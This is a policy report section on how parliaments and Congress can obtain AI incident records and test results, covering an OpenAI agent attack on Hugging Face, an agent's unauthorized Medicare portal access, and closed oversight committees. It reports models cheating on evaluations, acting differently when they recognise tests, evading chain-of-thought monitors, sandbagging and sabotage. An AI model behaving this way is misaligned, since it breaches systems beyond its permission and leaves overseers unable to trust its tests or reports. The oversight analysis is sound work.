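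Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit METR, which had studied the attack, urged companies and the government to publish more about AI incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The senators did not agree on what to do next.

Neither Hawley nor OpenAI appears to have published any answers or documents that the company produced after 1 October, and there is no sign that Hawley issued a subpoena. OpenAI may have given his staff material privately, but two months after the deadline, outsiders could not tell whether the Senate's investigation of the year's best-known AI incident had obtained any new records. The same is true of the House letter, which had a response deadline of 13 November.

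Nvidia responded faster when three Republican committee chairs wrote to its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November. According to IANS's *US: House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena* (2026), they gave him until 8 p.m. on 13 November to agree to an interview "or a subpoena will be issued". He testified 18 days later. The comparison isn't exact, because Huang was in the middle of a scandal and had strong reasons to cooperate. Still, unlike Casar, the chairs could back their request with a subpoena.

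Even subpoenas from state officials have not always brought full answers. Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson: OpenAI has not turned over everything state sought in subpoena*, reports the complaint of an Alabama official on 18 September. About two weeks later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI. The company told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued the company in November, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report that relies on the trade publication MediaPost. Unlike an attorney general, who can decide alone to go to court, a Senate committee first needs a vote of the whole Senate.

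Casar's position will improve in January, because he sits on the House oversight committee and the National Law Review expects Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, to become chair. Garcia has said that his staff has been preparing for months and that the committee will use its subpoena and contempt powers as needed. Hawley will lose his chairmanship. Blumenthal has been the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that pursued Backpage, so he may be able to repeat its methods.

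These committees will have to divide their attention between OpenAI's logs and other investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records the investigations planned as of late November, most of which concerned Nvidia and the Trump administration's dealings with it.

### The Medicare portal

An Australian parliamentary committee brought an OpenAI executive to a public hearing less than four weeks after the government learned that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent gained access on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). It had been researching public spending on health care, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI said its review found no access to patient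 records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August but did not email the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. It sent the message to a general mailbox.

Parliament already had a committee that could take up the matter, the joint select committee on AI it had set up in August. *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (SBS News, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologized and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He appeared in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) notes that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear.

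TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports that when members asked Kwon why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he testified that employees had treated the breach as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts to tell. He admitted this was a mistake. He said OpenAI would now notify those affected before it fully understood an incident, and that the week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. He also supported making such reports mandatory by law.

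Dave Orr, a witness from Anthropic, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. This was useful, if true, but the committee had no way to repeat the search.

It could not easily have forced Kwon to come, either. Australian committees can summon witnesses and documents, and parliament can punish a refusal with up to six months in prison or, for a company, a fine of up to A$25,000. That fine is trivial for a developer of OpenAI's size. The larger obstacle is that the executives and the logs are in California, where Australian officials can't enforce a summons and an American court is unlikely to enforce it for them.

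A British committee ran into the same limit in 2018, when Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to testify about disinformation. It still obtained internal Facebook documents, because an American software executive who had acquired them in a lawsuit against the company was visiting London, and the House of Commons compelled him to hand them over. Parliaments can compel people within their borders to testify and produce documents, so OpenAI's plan to build a team in Australia might give the Australian committee more witnesses to call. But those employees might know little about a test conducted in San Francisco.

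Parliament had more success getting records from its own government. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government released emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age based its timeline on them. The messages let members check Kwon's account against records that OpenAI had not prepared for the hearing. They also revealed delays in Canberra, which a letter to OpenAI would not have revealed.

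The committee's greatest leverage over a foreign company comes from the laws the company would have to follow in Australia. On 12 October it recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading developers to report safety findings and incidents. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that developers would also have to meet clear deadlines for reporting incidents to the government, and that a company training frontier models in Australia would have to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to them. The government has since accepted the recommendations of its own review of the breach, including mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties. It plans legislation for 2027.

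Almost all of this information would go to the government. For parliament itself, the committee proposed an ongoing inquiry to monitor AI, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). UA.News reported that the final report was due at the end of November, but it does not seem to have appeared by 4 December. Unless the legislation gives the ongoing inquiry a right to the incident reports, its members will have to rely on ministers for them.

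### What a standing right would add to a subpoena

No committee could have subpoenaed the messages on the agents' unauthorized boards before July, because nobody in Congress knew the boards existed. A standing duty to supply certain records after every incident, or at regular intervals, would not have required Congress to know about the boards.

A statute could also require developers to keep the logs of their most capable models' tests for, say, three years, so that the logs still exist if a committee later subpoenas them. Destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime, but a company that routinely deletes old logs before any inquiry begins has usually broken no law. Thousands of agents can generate far more text than a developer would otherwise want to keep.

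*Maloney v. Murphy* shows how to draft a ranking member's right to records. The statute should specify who may sue and in which court, since judges may otherwise decide that individual members have no standing. Even then, a court might hold that Congress can't give its members a right to sue, so it would be safer to give the right to the committee as a whole.

The enforcement provisions need the most careful drafting. A law could fine a developer for each day it withholds a record, without waiting for a chamber to vote on contempt. But Congress cannot collect the fines itself, because enforcing the law against the public is the executive's job. If the Justice Department did nothing, the committee would have to sue for the documents.

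Congress could speed up those lawsuits by extending section 1365 to the House, stating plainly that the section covers companies, and telling the courts to hear such cases ahead of others. In December 2021 the House passed a bill that would have given both chambers a right to sue and sped up the cases, but the Senate did not pass it. If the daily penalty had also kept running during the litigation, Ferrer would have had much less to gain from 14 months of delay.

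No standing right could cover everything a committee might want. A list of required records would probably include test logs and incident reports, but not an executive's reply to a worried employee. Congress could add all internal communications about safety to the list, but employees might stop putting their concerns in writing if they knew a committee would read them. A committee would still need a subpoena for internal messages and for testimony under oath, though it could write a much more precise one if it had already read the logs.

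## Closed-door oversight of safety and security agencies

Agencies that test AI models hold information they cannot discuss at a public hearing. A test of a model's hacking ability may produce a working attack on software that hospitals still use. The agency may also have promised the developer confidentiality. A committee that wants to know whether the testers are competent, and whether anyone acted on their results, has to hear some answers in private.

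Parliaments have overseen intelligence services behind closed doors for decades. Britain and Germany both have statutory committees that do this. The German government must volunteer important information to its committee, while the British government's duty is mostly to respond to requests.

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee in 1994 and strengthened it through the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. The committee has nine members from the Commons and the Lords. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, each house appoints its own, and the members choose their chair. In July 2020 they elected Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, the candidate Boris Johnson's government wanted. Johnson's party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group the same day, but he kept the chair.

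The Intelligence and Security Committee may examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It can oversee other security work only if it and the prime minister have listed that work in a published memorandum. The committee names five more bodies in its current remit, including Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force. When prosecutors dropped a case against two men accused of spying for China, the committee obtained the intelligence behind the case and agreed to investigate how officials had used it. But the prosecution service is outside the committee's remit, as it noted in a *Press Notice* (2025) that October.

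When the committee requests information, an agency head must supply it or reply that a secretary of state has decided to withhold it. Under the 1994 law, agency heads could refuse sensitive material on their own judgment. Schedule 1 to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* gives ministers two grounds for refusal. One is that the information is sensitive, for instance because it would reveal sources or methods, and that national security requires keeping it from the committee. The other is that a minister could properly refuse to give it to an ordinary select committee. This second ground isn't limited to national security, so a minister might use it to protect a company's trade secrets or officials' private advice.

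Information about operations has extra protection. The committee can demand information about a particular operation only if the prime minister has asked it to examine that operation, or if the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest. Otherwise it relies on information the agencies volunteer. It has examined current operations with ministers' agreement "on numerous occasions", according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *News* page.

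The committee must make a request to use any of these rights, so they are of little use when it doesn't know what to ask for. In July 2025, for example, the committee opened an inquiry into a leak of data about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The Ministry of Defence had kept the leak secret for almost two years with the help of a court order, and had not told the committee, even though its members routinely handle secrets.

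Before publishing a report, the Intelligence and Security Committee must send it to the prime minister. It must then remove anything that the prime minister, after consulting the committee, considers harmful to the agencies' work. The committee must also state whether it has removed anything on this ground, and asterisks mark the cuts. By the time a report reaches the prime minister, the committee has normally negotiated the text with the agencies, according to its account of the process.

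The act sets no deadline for the prime minister to clear a report. By convention the committee asks for an answer within ten working days, but in 2023 it sent a report on China on 15 May and waited until 21 June for clearance. It sent Johnson a report on Russia in October 2019, eight weeks before a general election, and he cleared it just after the vote. Parliament then had to appoint a new committee, which published the report in July 2020.

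### The detainee inquiry

The Intelligence and Security Committee has investigated British involvement in American renditions (secret transfers of prisoners between countries) under both its old and its new powers. In 2007 it largely cleared the agencies without having seen some of the relevant documents. For its second investigation, published as *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018), it reviewed 40,000 documents and took 50 hours of oral evidence.

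The second report was far more critical. It identified 232 cases in which British personnel appeared to have kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected, or in the committee's view should have suspected, that a detainee had been mistreated. In 28 cases, the agencies had suggested or planned rendition operations, or agreed to ones that others proposed. In three more, MI5 or MI6 had paid or offered to pay part of the cost of a rendition.

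The committee then wanted to question the officers who had been on the ground. The prime minister, Theresa May, imposed restrictions based on seniority and involvement in legal proceedings, which cut the list of possible witnesses to four. Even those four could not discuss specific cases. The committee decided it could not produce a credible account on these terms, so it ended the inquiry and published what it had found, warning readers that the report was not definitive.

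Greater access to files had evidently changed the committee's conclusions. But some files were missing or incomplete, and documents alone were unlikely to settle whether senior officials had deliberately ignored the abuse. An AI committee would have a similar problem if it could read a safety agency's test results but not question the staff who wrote them. The results might show that a model was dangerous, but not who had received the warning or why nobody acted.

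### Who pays the committee's staff

The British committee's staff sit within the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, even though the committee oversees parts of that department. In 2013 the government agreed that the staff should move out and that safeguards would protect them until then. The committee complained in a *Press Notice* (2025) that these safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled" by May 2025.

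The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) reports that the Cabinet Office cut the committee's office to nine staff and a budget of £1.425 million for 2024/25, down from the intended 15.1 full-time equivalent staff and £1.84 million. Meanwhile, the organizations it oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. At times the committee could not carry out its statutory functions. It also had no members between 30 May and 16 December 2024, because a general election dissolves the committee and Parliament took months to appoint a new one.

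In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in money and staff that the committee wanted. He did not promise that the staff would leave the department, because officials were still working with the committee on "the best operating model".

The Cabinet Office made the committee's legal rights harder to use during these years by controlling its budget, even though Parliament had not weakened those rights. Congress avoids most of this danger by paying its own committee staff. The danger would return if a committee had no engineers of its own and borrowed them from the agency whose tests it was checking.

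### Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel

Germany's panel has existed under various names since 1978. In 2009 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, wrote it into the constitution and gave it rights to see files, question officials and enter premises, according to a later Bundestag reform bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur weiteren Fortentwicklung der parlamentarischen Kontrolle der Nachrichtendienste* (2016). The Bundestag elects the panel from among its own members, and each candidate needs a majority of the whole house, so the larger parties can keep out a smaller one. In June 2025 candidates from the far-right AfD and the Left failed to get that majority.

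The panel's governing act, the *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes* (2009), is available on the official site Gesetze im Internet. Under its 2017 text, which the Bundestag has since amended, the government must inform the panel "comprehensively" about the general work of the three federal intelligence services and about events of particular importance. Three kinds of event always count:

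- major changes in the security situation at home or abroad;
- internal events that seriously affect how a service does its job;
- individual incidents that have become the subject of political debate or news reports.

The second item would suit an AI safety agency well. If a developer cut off the agency's access to its models, or if half the agency's testers resigned, a committee would want to know at once, even though neither event is an AI incident. The third item mostly helps a committee get details of something it has already heard about.

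Under its rules of procedure, published by the Bundestag, the panel also treats every intelligence topic on the agenda of the regular intelligence meeting at the Chancellery as an event of particular importance. The government then has difficulty arguing that a matter was too minor for the panel, because its own senior officials thought it worth discussing. An American statute could similarly require notice of any AI incident that reaches the White House task force.

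The panel can demand stored data and files, including the originals if necessary. It can enter any office of the three services at any time. It can question their staff, who must answer fully and truthfully. The government must comply without delay, but it may refuse for compelling reasons, such as protecting a source, a third party's personal rights or the core of its own decision-making. The responsible minister must explain each refusal to the panel.

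The panel's nine or so members have other duties and little time to read files, so the act provides for a standing official to do it. This official investigates on the panel's instructions, both routinely and in individual cases, with the same rights to files, premises and witnesses as the panel. The president of the Bundestag appoints the official on the panel's proposal for five years, renewable once. Three quarters of the panel must agree to dismiss the official early against their will. The official also manages the panel's staff, whose funding has its own chapter in the Bundestag's budget, so the departments they inspect do not control it.

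This post would be the most useful feature of the two committees to copy for AI, with a change to the required qualifications. German law requires the holder to be qualified as a judge or for the senior non-technical civil service, but someone who inspects a model-testing agency would need to be able to read an evaluation log and judge whether the test measured what its designers claimed.

The panel needs two thirds of its members to take the government to the Constitutional Court, and two thirds of those present to publish an assessment of an event. Any single member can call a meeting and demand a briefing, but a minority that dislikes the answer can do little about it. Opposition members complained in a motion printed by the Bundestag (2020) that the panel still depended on tips from the services or the media to discover a problem, and then on the government for information about it. They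 had a political reason to complain, but the panel's rights were already among the strongest in Europe. According to *Features of oversight bodies*, from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, France's equivalent cannot obtain information on current operations, surveillance methods or exchanges with foreign services.

The German duty is also limited to information that the services are free to share, which usually excludes what a foreign agency gave them in confidence. The government must at least tell the panel about the obstacle and, if asked, take suitable steps to get permission. This limit would matter even more for AI, because safety agencies often receive model access under nondisclosure agreements and could withhold information on the same ground. An AI statute could avoid the problem by requiring every such agreement to allow disclosure to the named committee.

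### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute appears to have no statutory basis. The government set it up in 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and developers voluntarily let it test their models. No committee has a statutory right to its results.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee oversees the department under the Commons' own rules. It can call the institute's leaders to give evidence, in private if it wishes. But civil servants testify on behalf of ministers, who decide what they may disclose. If a minister refuses to release a test report, the committee's main recourse is to complain publicly or ask the whole House to demand the report.

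The Intelligence and Security Committee has the secure rooms and cleared staff, but the institute is not on the list of bodies it oversees. It can ask GCHQ about any joint work with the institute on AI, but that would cover only part of what the institute does. In its 2025 annual report notice, the committee described a "significant - and widening - gap" in oversight, because new security teams were appearing in departments whose select committees could not fully examine secret work. The institute fits that description, although the committee did not name it.

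The prime minister and the committee could close the gap without an act of Parliament by adding the institute's security work to their memorandum, which the government was already reviewing in April 2026. The committee could then require test results, and only a minister could refuse them. Canada needs no list because its national security committee, created by statute in 2017, may review any department's activity that relates to national security or intelligence. A new AI agency therefore comes within that committee's remit as soon as it starts such work.

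Adding the institute to the committee's remit would give the prime minister a say over anything the committee wrote about it, even though the institute publishes some of its research. The science committee would have to keep its own role, since most questions about the institute, such as whether it can hire and keep good engineers, need no secrecy.

### Classified tests in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release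 it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory licensing scheme.

It also provides for officials to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not provide for sharing them with Congress or require reports to any committee. A developer might therefore read the government's assessment of its model while the legislators who fund the testing have no express right to see it.

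Committees would have to rely on older rights. The two intelligence committees have the strongest claim, because the NSA must keep them fully and currently informed of its intelligence activities. But the NSA also protects government networks, and its lawyers could argue that testing an American company's product belongs to that separate job and is not an intelligence activity. The intelligence committees would probably get the test results anyway if they insisted, because they write the yearly bill that authorizes the agency's work.

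Other committees have weaker positions. The Armed Services committees oversee the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and the Homeland Security committees oversee the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Either pair could ask for a classified briefing and issue a subpoena if the department refused. The House Science and Senate Commerce committees know the most about the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, which has no founding statute. The order gives the department only a consulting role, so it may not hold all the results. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act before it, has no particular right to read the classified scores of the models it would be writing rules for.

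The need for access soon became clear. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models about two weeks after the order. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign nationals. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

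Anthropic thought the weakness too narrow to justify the withdrawal, while White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards. A committee would have needed the technical evidence to judge who was right. Four House members from both parties instead wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask about the legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the government was choosing who could use new models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI policy and was about to join OpenAI, said its requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

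Congress could add a paragraph to the next intelligence authorization act requiring the NSA to send the intelligence committees each assessment of a covered model within, say, seven days of completing it, along with any decision to restrict the model's release. The act could also direct the agency to prepare a version at a lower classification for the committees that write AI law. Unlike most AI provisions, this one would place no new duty on companies, so the industry would have less reason to oppose it.

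### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it by decision in January 2024. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the office. The act does not entitle any committee of the European Parliament to those reports.

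Parliament has general powers over the Commission. Its members can put questions that the Commission must answer, and it can set up a temporary committee of inquiry into suspected maladministration or breaches of EU law, or dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties have set up a joint working group to follow how the Commission applies the act. The group's members can invite AI Office officials to answer questions about their work, but the act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, so it could answer a question about a particular model truthfully and still leave out everything useful. An agreement between the two institutions allows the Commission to share confidential papers under security precautions, but this gives Parliament less access than the German panel, which has the right to enter offices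 and inspect files.

The EU has dealt with a similar problem at Europol, its police agency. After the Commission proposed a reform in 2013, Abazi's *The Future of Europol's Parliamentary Oversight* cautioned against overestimating the European Parliament's power to oversee the agency, particularly its access to classified information. The 2016 regulation created a joint scrutiny group of members of the European and national parliaments, which can require Europol's director to appear before it. The AI Office has no equivalent group. Creating one would make particular legislators responsible for requesting secret information, though it would not guarantee them access.

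### What members give up

Legislators who join a closed committee agree not to repeat what they learn there. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was wrong, but he couldn't say so. The public found out three months later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor.

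Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has itself acknowledged this drawback. In 2023 the chairman of the Manchester Arena bombing inquiry suggested that the committee might monitor whether the security services carried out his secret recommendations. It declined because it "cannot be transparent about its work", which would frustrate the people who most wanted to follow progress. A closed committee would likewise frustrate anyone harmed by an AI system who hoped it would find out what went wrong.

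Defenders of closed committees reply that an open hearing would never have obtained the material. The detainee inquiry supports them. Academics who had spent years researching British involvement in rendition wrote in The Conversation's *The stain of Britain's part in torture and rendition will never wash away* that the committee had revealed more abuse than they had documented. The findings also had some effect. The prime minister invited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which inspects the agencies, to propose improvements to the official guidance on detainees (IPCO, 2018).

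A closed committee can also use secret information to shape legislation without revealing it. In a 2024 surveillance law, the British committee secured limits on which public bodies could compel telecoms companies to disclose communications data. It also persuaded Parliament to give intelligence officers a limited defense for certain offenses overseas instead of the blanket exemption the government had proposed. Other members who trusted the committee could vote for the changes without reading the intelligence. An AI committee could similarly help set rules such as the threshold at which a developer must report a dangerous capability.

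That trust will be harder to earn in AI, where committee members may have taken the industry's money and outsiders could not check whether they had asked difficult questions. The German rules partly address this by requiring the panel to hold a public hearing with the heads of the services once a year. The panel must also report to the Bundestag at least twice in each parliamentary term, including on whether the government has met its duty to inform the panel. A committee overseeing an AI agency could similarly report, without revealing what any tests found, that officials had withheld the results.

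Much of what a safety agency knows would not need to stay secret for long. A description of an unpatched software flaw is dangerous until someone fixes the flaw. Basic facts about the agency's testing are much less sensitive, although companies may prefer to keep them private. These include how many models the agency tested, how much time each developer allowed, and whether the developer fixed what the testers found. Someone has to separate the two kinds of information, and an agency that does this alone may hide its own mistakes.

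Britain tried giving that job to legislators in 2026. The House of Commons demanded a set of government papers on 4 February, and the government agreed that the Intelligence and Security Committee would consider proposed redactions. The committee reported in a *Press Notice* (2026) of 11 March that it had examined one document and directed that the redaction go ahead. An AI committee could review a safety agency's redactions in the same way before the agency published a test report. However, the first British ruling favoured the government, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if the members and a minister disagreed.

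## Whether a committee can understand what it is told

A committee that receives a model's full test results may still be unable to tell how dangerous the model is. The company may have left something out. The members and their staff may lack the training to interpret the results. Or nobody may know, including the engineers who built the model. All three could be called a lack of transparency, but a statute can do much more about some of them than others.

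After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI withheld some of the logs that Greg Casar and his colleagues requested. A legal duty backed by penalties might have made the company hand them over. But if it had sent everything, Casar's staff would have had to read the records of more than a thousand AI agents, and many of those records ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Congress could deal with that by paying for engineers and computing. Even with a legal duty and a bigger budget, the members could not have learned whether the same agents might do something worse next time, because nobody had a reliable way to find out.

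### What developers don't know about their own models

Researchers usually study a model through evaluations, giving it questions or tasks and analyzing its responses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it was "very difficult" to ensure that the results reveal much about behavior outside the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who works on evaluations, said the difficulty grows when researchers test several AI systems working together, because more things can affect the result.

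A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by lying or hiding what they had done. Across 26 evaluations, the training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the task might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the task was described as a test and more common if it wasn't. They could not rule out that the models' recognition of tests explained part of the improvement.

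Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated, by exploiting flaws in the tests or using forbidden methods, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

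| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. A committee that received only the standard figure of 11.3 hours would not have known how uncertain it was.

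OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. Developers watch for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decline in monitorability "substantial".

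OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall, and it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The drop is encouraging, but some of it could reflect weaker monitoring if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning. Readers can consider that possibility because OpenAI published both findings together. A yearly report to Congress that gave only the number of flags would seem entirely positive.

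METR had raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It said that checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing doesn't provide.

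Some safety experts expect the problem to get worse. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), the experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

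A statute could require a developer to tell a named committee, before release, if a new model is harder to monitor than the last one, though it could not make the model's reasoning readable. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, but a competitor might not. Without something like Kokotajlo's standard, each company would choose its own measure, so the duty would work imperfectly at first. A statute could also require an agency that sends a committee a test score to include the range of plausible results and explain why they differ. This would cost almost nothing and would at least let members know when the experts were guessing.

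### Six days at OpenAI

Even experts invited by a company can find it hard to understand an incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026 to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually frank about what they could not do.

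The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read came from its final week. A legislative committee would probably care most about the excluded subjects, since they concern the company's conduct and not just the agents'.

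OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. The researchers said that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers of the public version cannot check this. The private version they gave OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. The company allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. A committee with a right to the private version could judge for itself whether the cuts mattered.

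The researchers also could not query the main model in the attack, an unreleased system that Hawley's letter linked to 95 percent of the agents' attack activity. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution was reasonable, but while it was in place, nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to learn what had triggered the behavior or how far it might go.

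The researchers depended on OpenAI for other evidence, and it often supplied what they asked for. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 agent records, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300 records. This led them to revise their report substantially. A committee that had accepted the first set might never have realized how much was missing.

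Three researchers could not read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events uncritically. The researchers didn't catch the assistants lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Some of the agent records were also incomplete or unreliable.

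METR took no payment for the investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers knew that their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back.

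A statute could have removed most of these limits by letting the investigators choose their own questions and dates, see the internal decisions that came before the attack, and send an unredacted report to a committee. More time and staff would have reduced their reliance on AI assistants. It would have been much harder to establish whether the agents were willing to do something more harmful in other circumstances. That question was outside the agreed scope, and even if OpenAI had allowed it, the answer would have depended on experiments with a model that might recognize them as tests.

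### Experts who work for Congress

Members of Congress have long complained that they depend on the people they oversee for technical advice. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said, "We have to take a great deal on faith." Senator Edward Bartlett observed that year that the scientists who advised committees on a program were often the ones who had conceived it and would spend its money. Both remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history of the agency Congress set up in 1972 to deal with the problem.

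A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. A committee chair could request a study, on their own initiative or for the senior minority member. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. For most of the office's last decade, the law capped its staff at 143 employees, who relied heavily on contractors and outside experts. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. The office produced about 750 reports and other papers, which were meant to set out Congress's options without recommending one.

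No agency or company had the right to edit the office's findings before they reached committees. The law required the office to give each assessment to the committee that had requested it, and The Scientist noted in 1995 that finished reports went to Congress and the public at the same time. The board could withhold sensitive material from the public, but its members were legislators.

The office was often slow. Its studies could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Conservatives also accused the office of bias after it published a skeptical assessment of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, while defenders said it had simply judged that the technology would not work. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off its funding as part of a wider effort to shrink government,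 arguing that other agencies duplicated its work.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office. Reviving the office, as Chris Van Hollen proposes, would require money and new appointments to its board and advisory council. A House attempt to provide $6 million in 2019 failed. Under that law, agencies must supply information the office requests, and its board can issue subpoenas by majority vote. Because the parties have equal numbers on the board, neither could issue one alone. The law bars the office from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it would probably need contractors or an amendment to test AI models. It would also need to produce much shorter work than it was known for, such as a two-page explanation of an incident notice within a few days.

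After 1995 Congress gradually turned to its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, for some of this work. The agency published its first technology assessment, on using biometrics such as fingerprints at the border, in 2002 and had completed 16 by 2019. That year it created a science and technology team of 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The agency can demand records from federal departments and sue if they refuse. It normally lets a department comment on a draft, but it decides what the final report contains.

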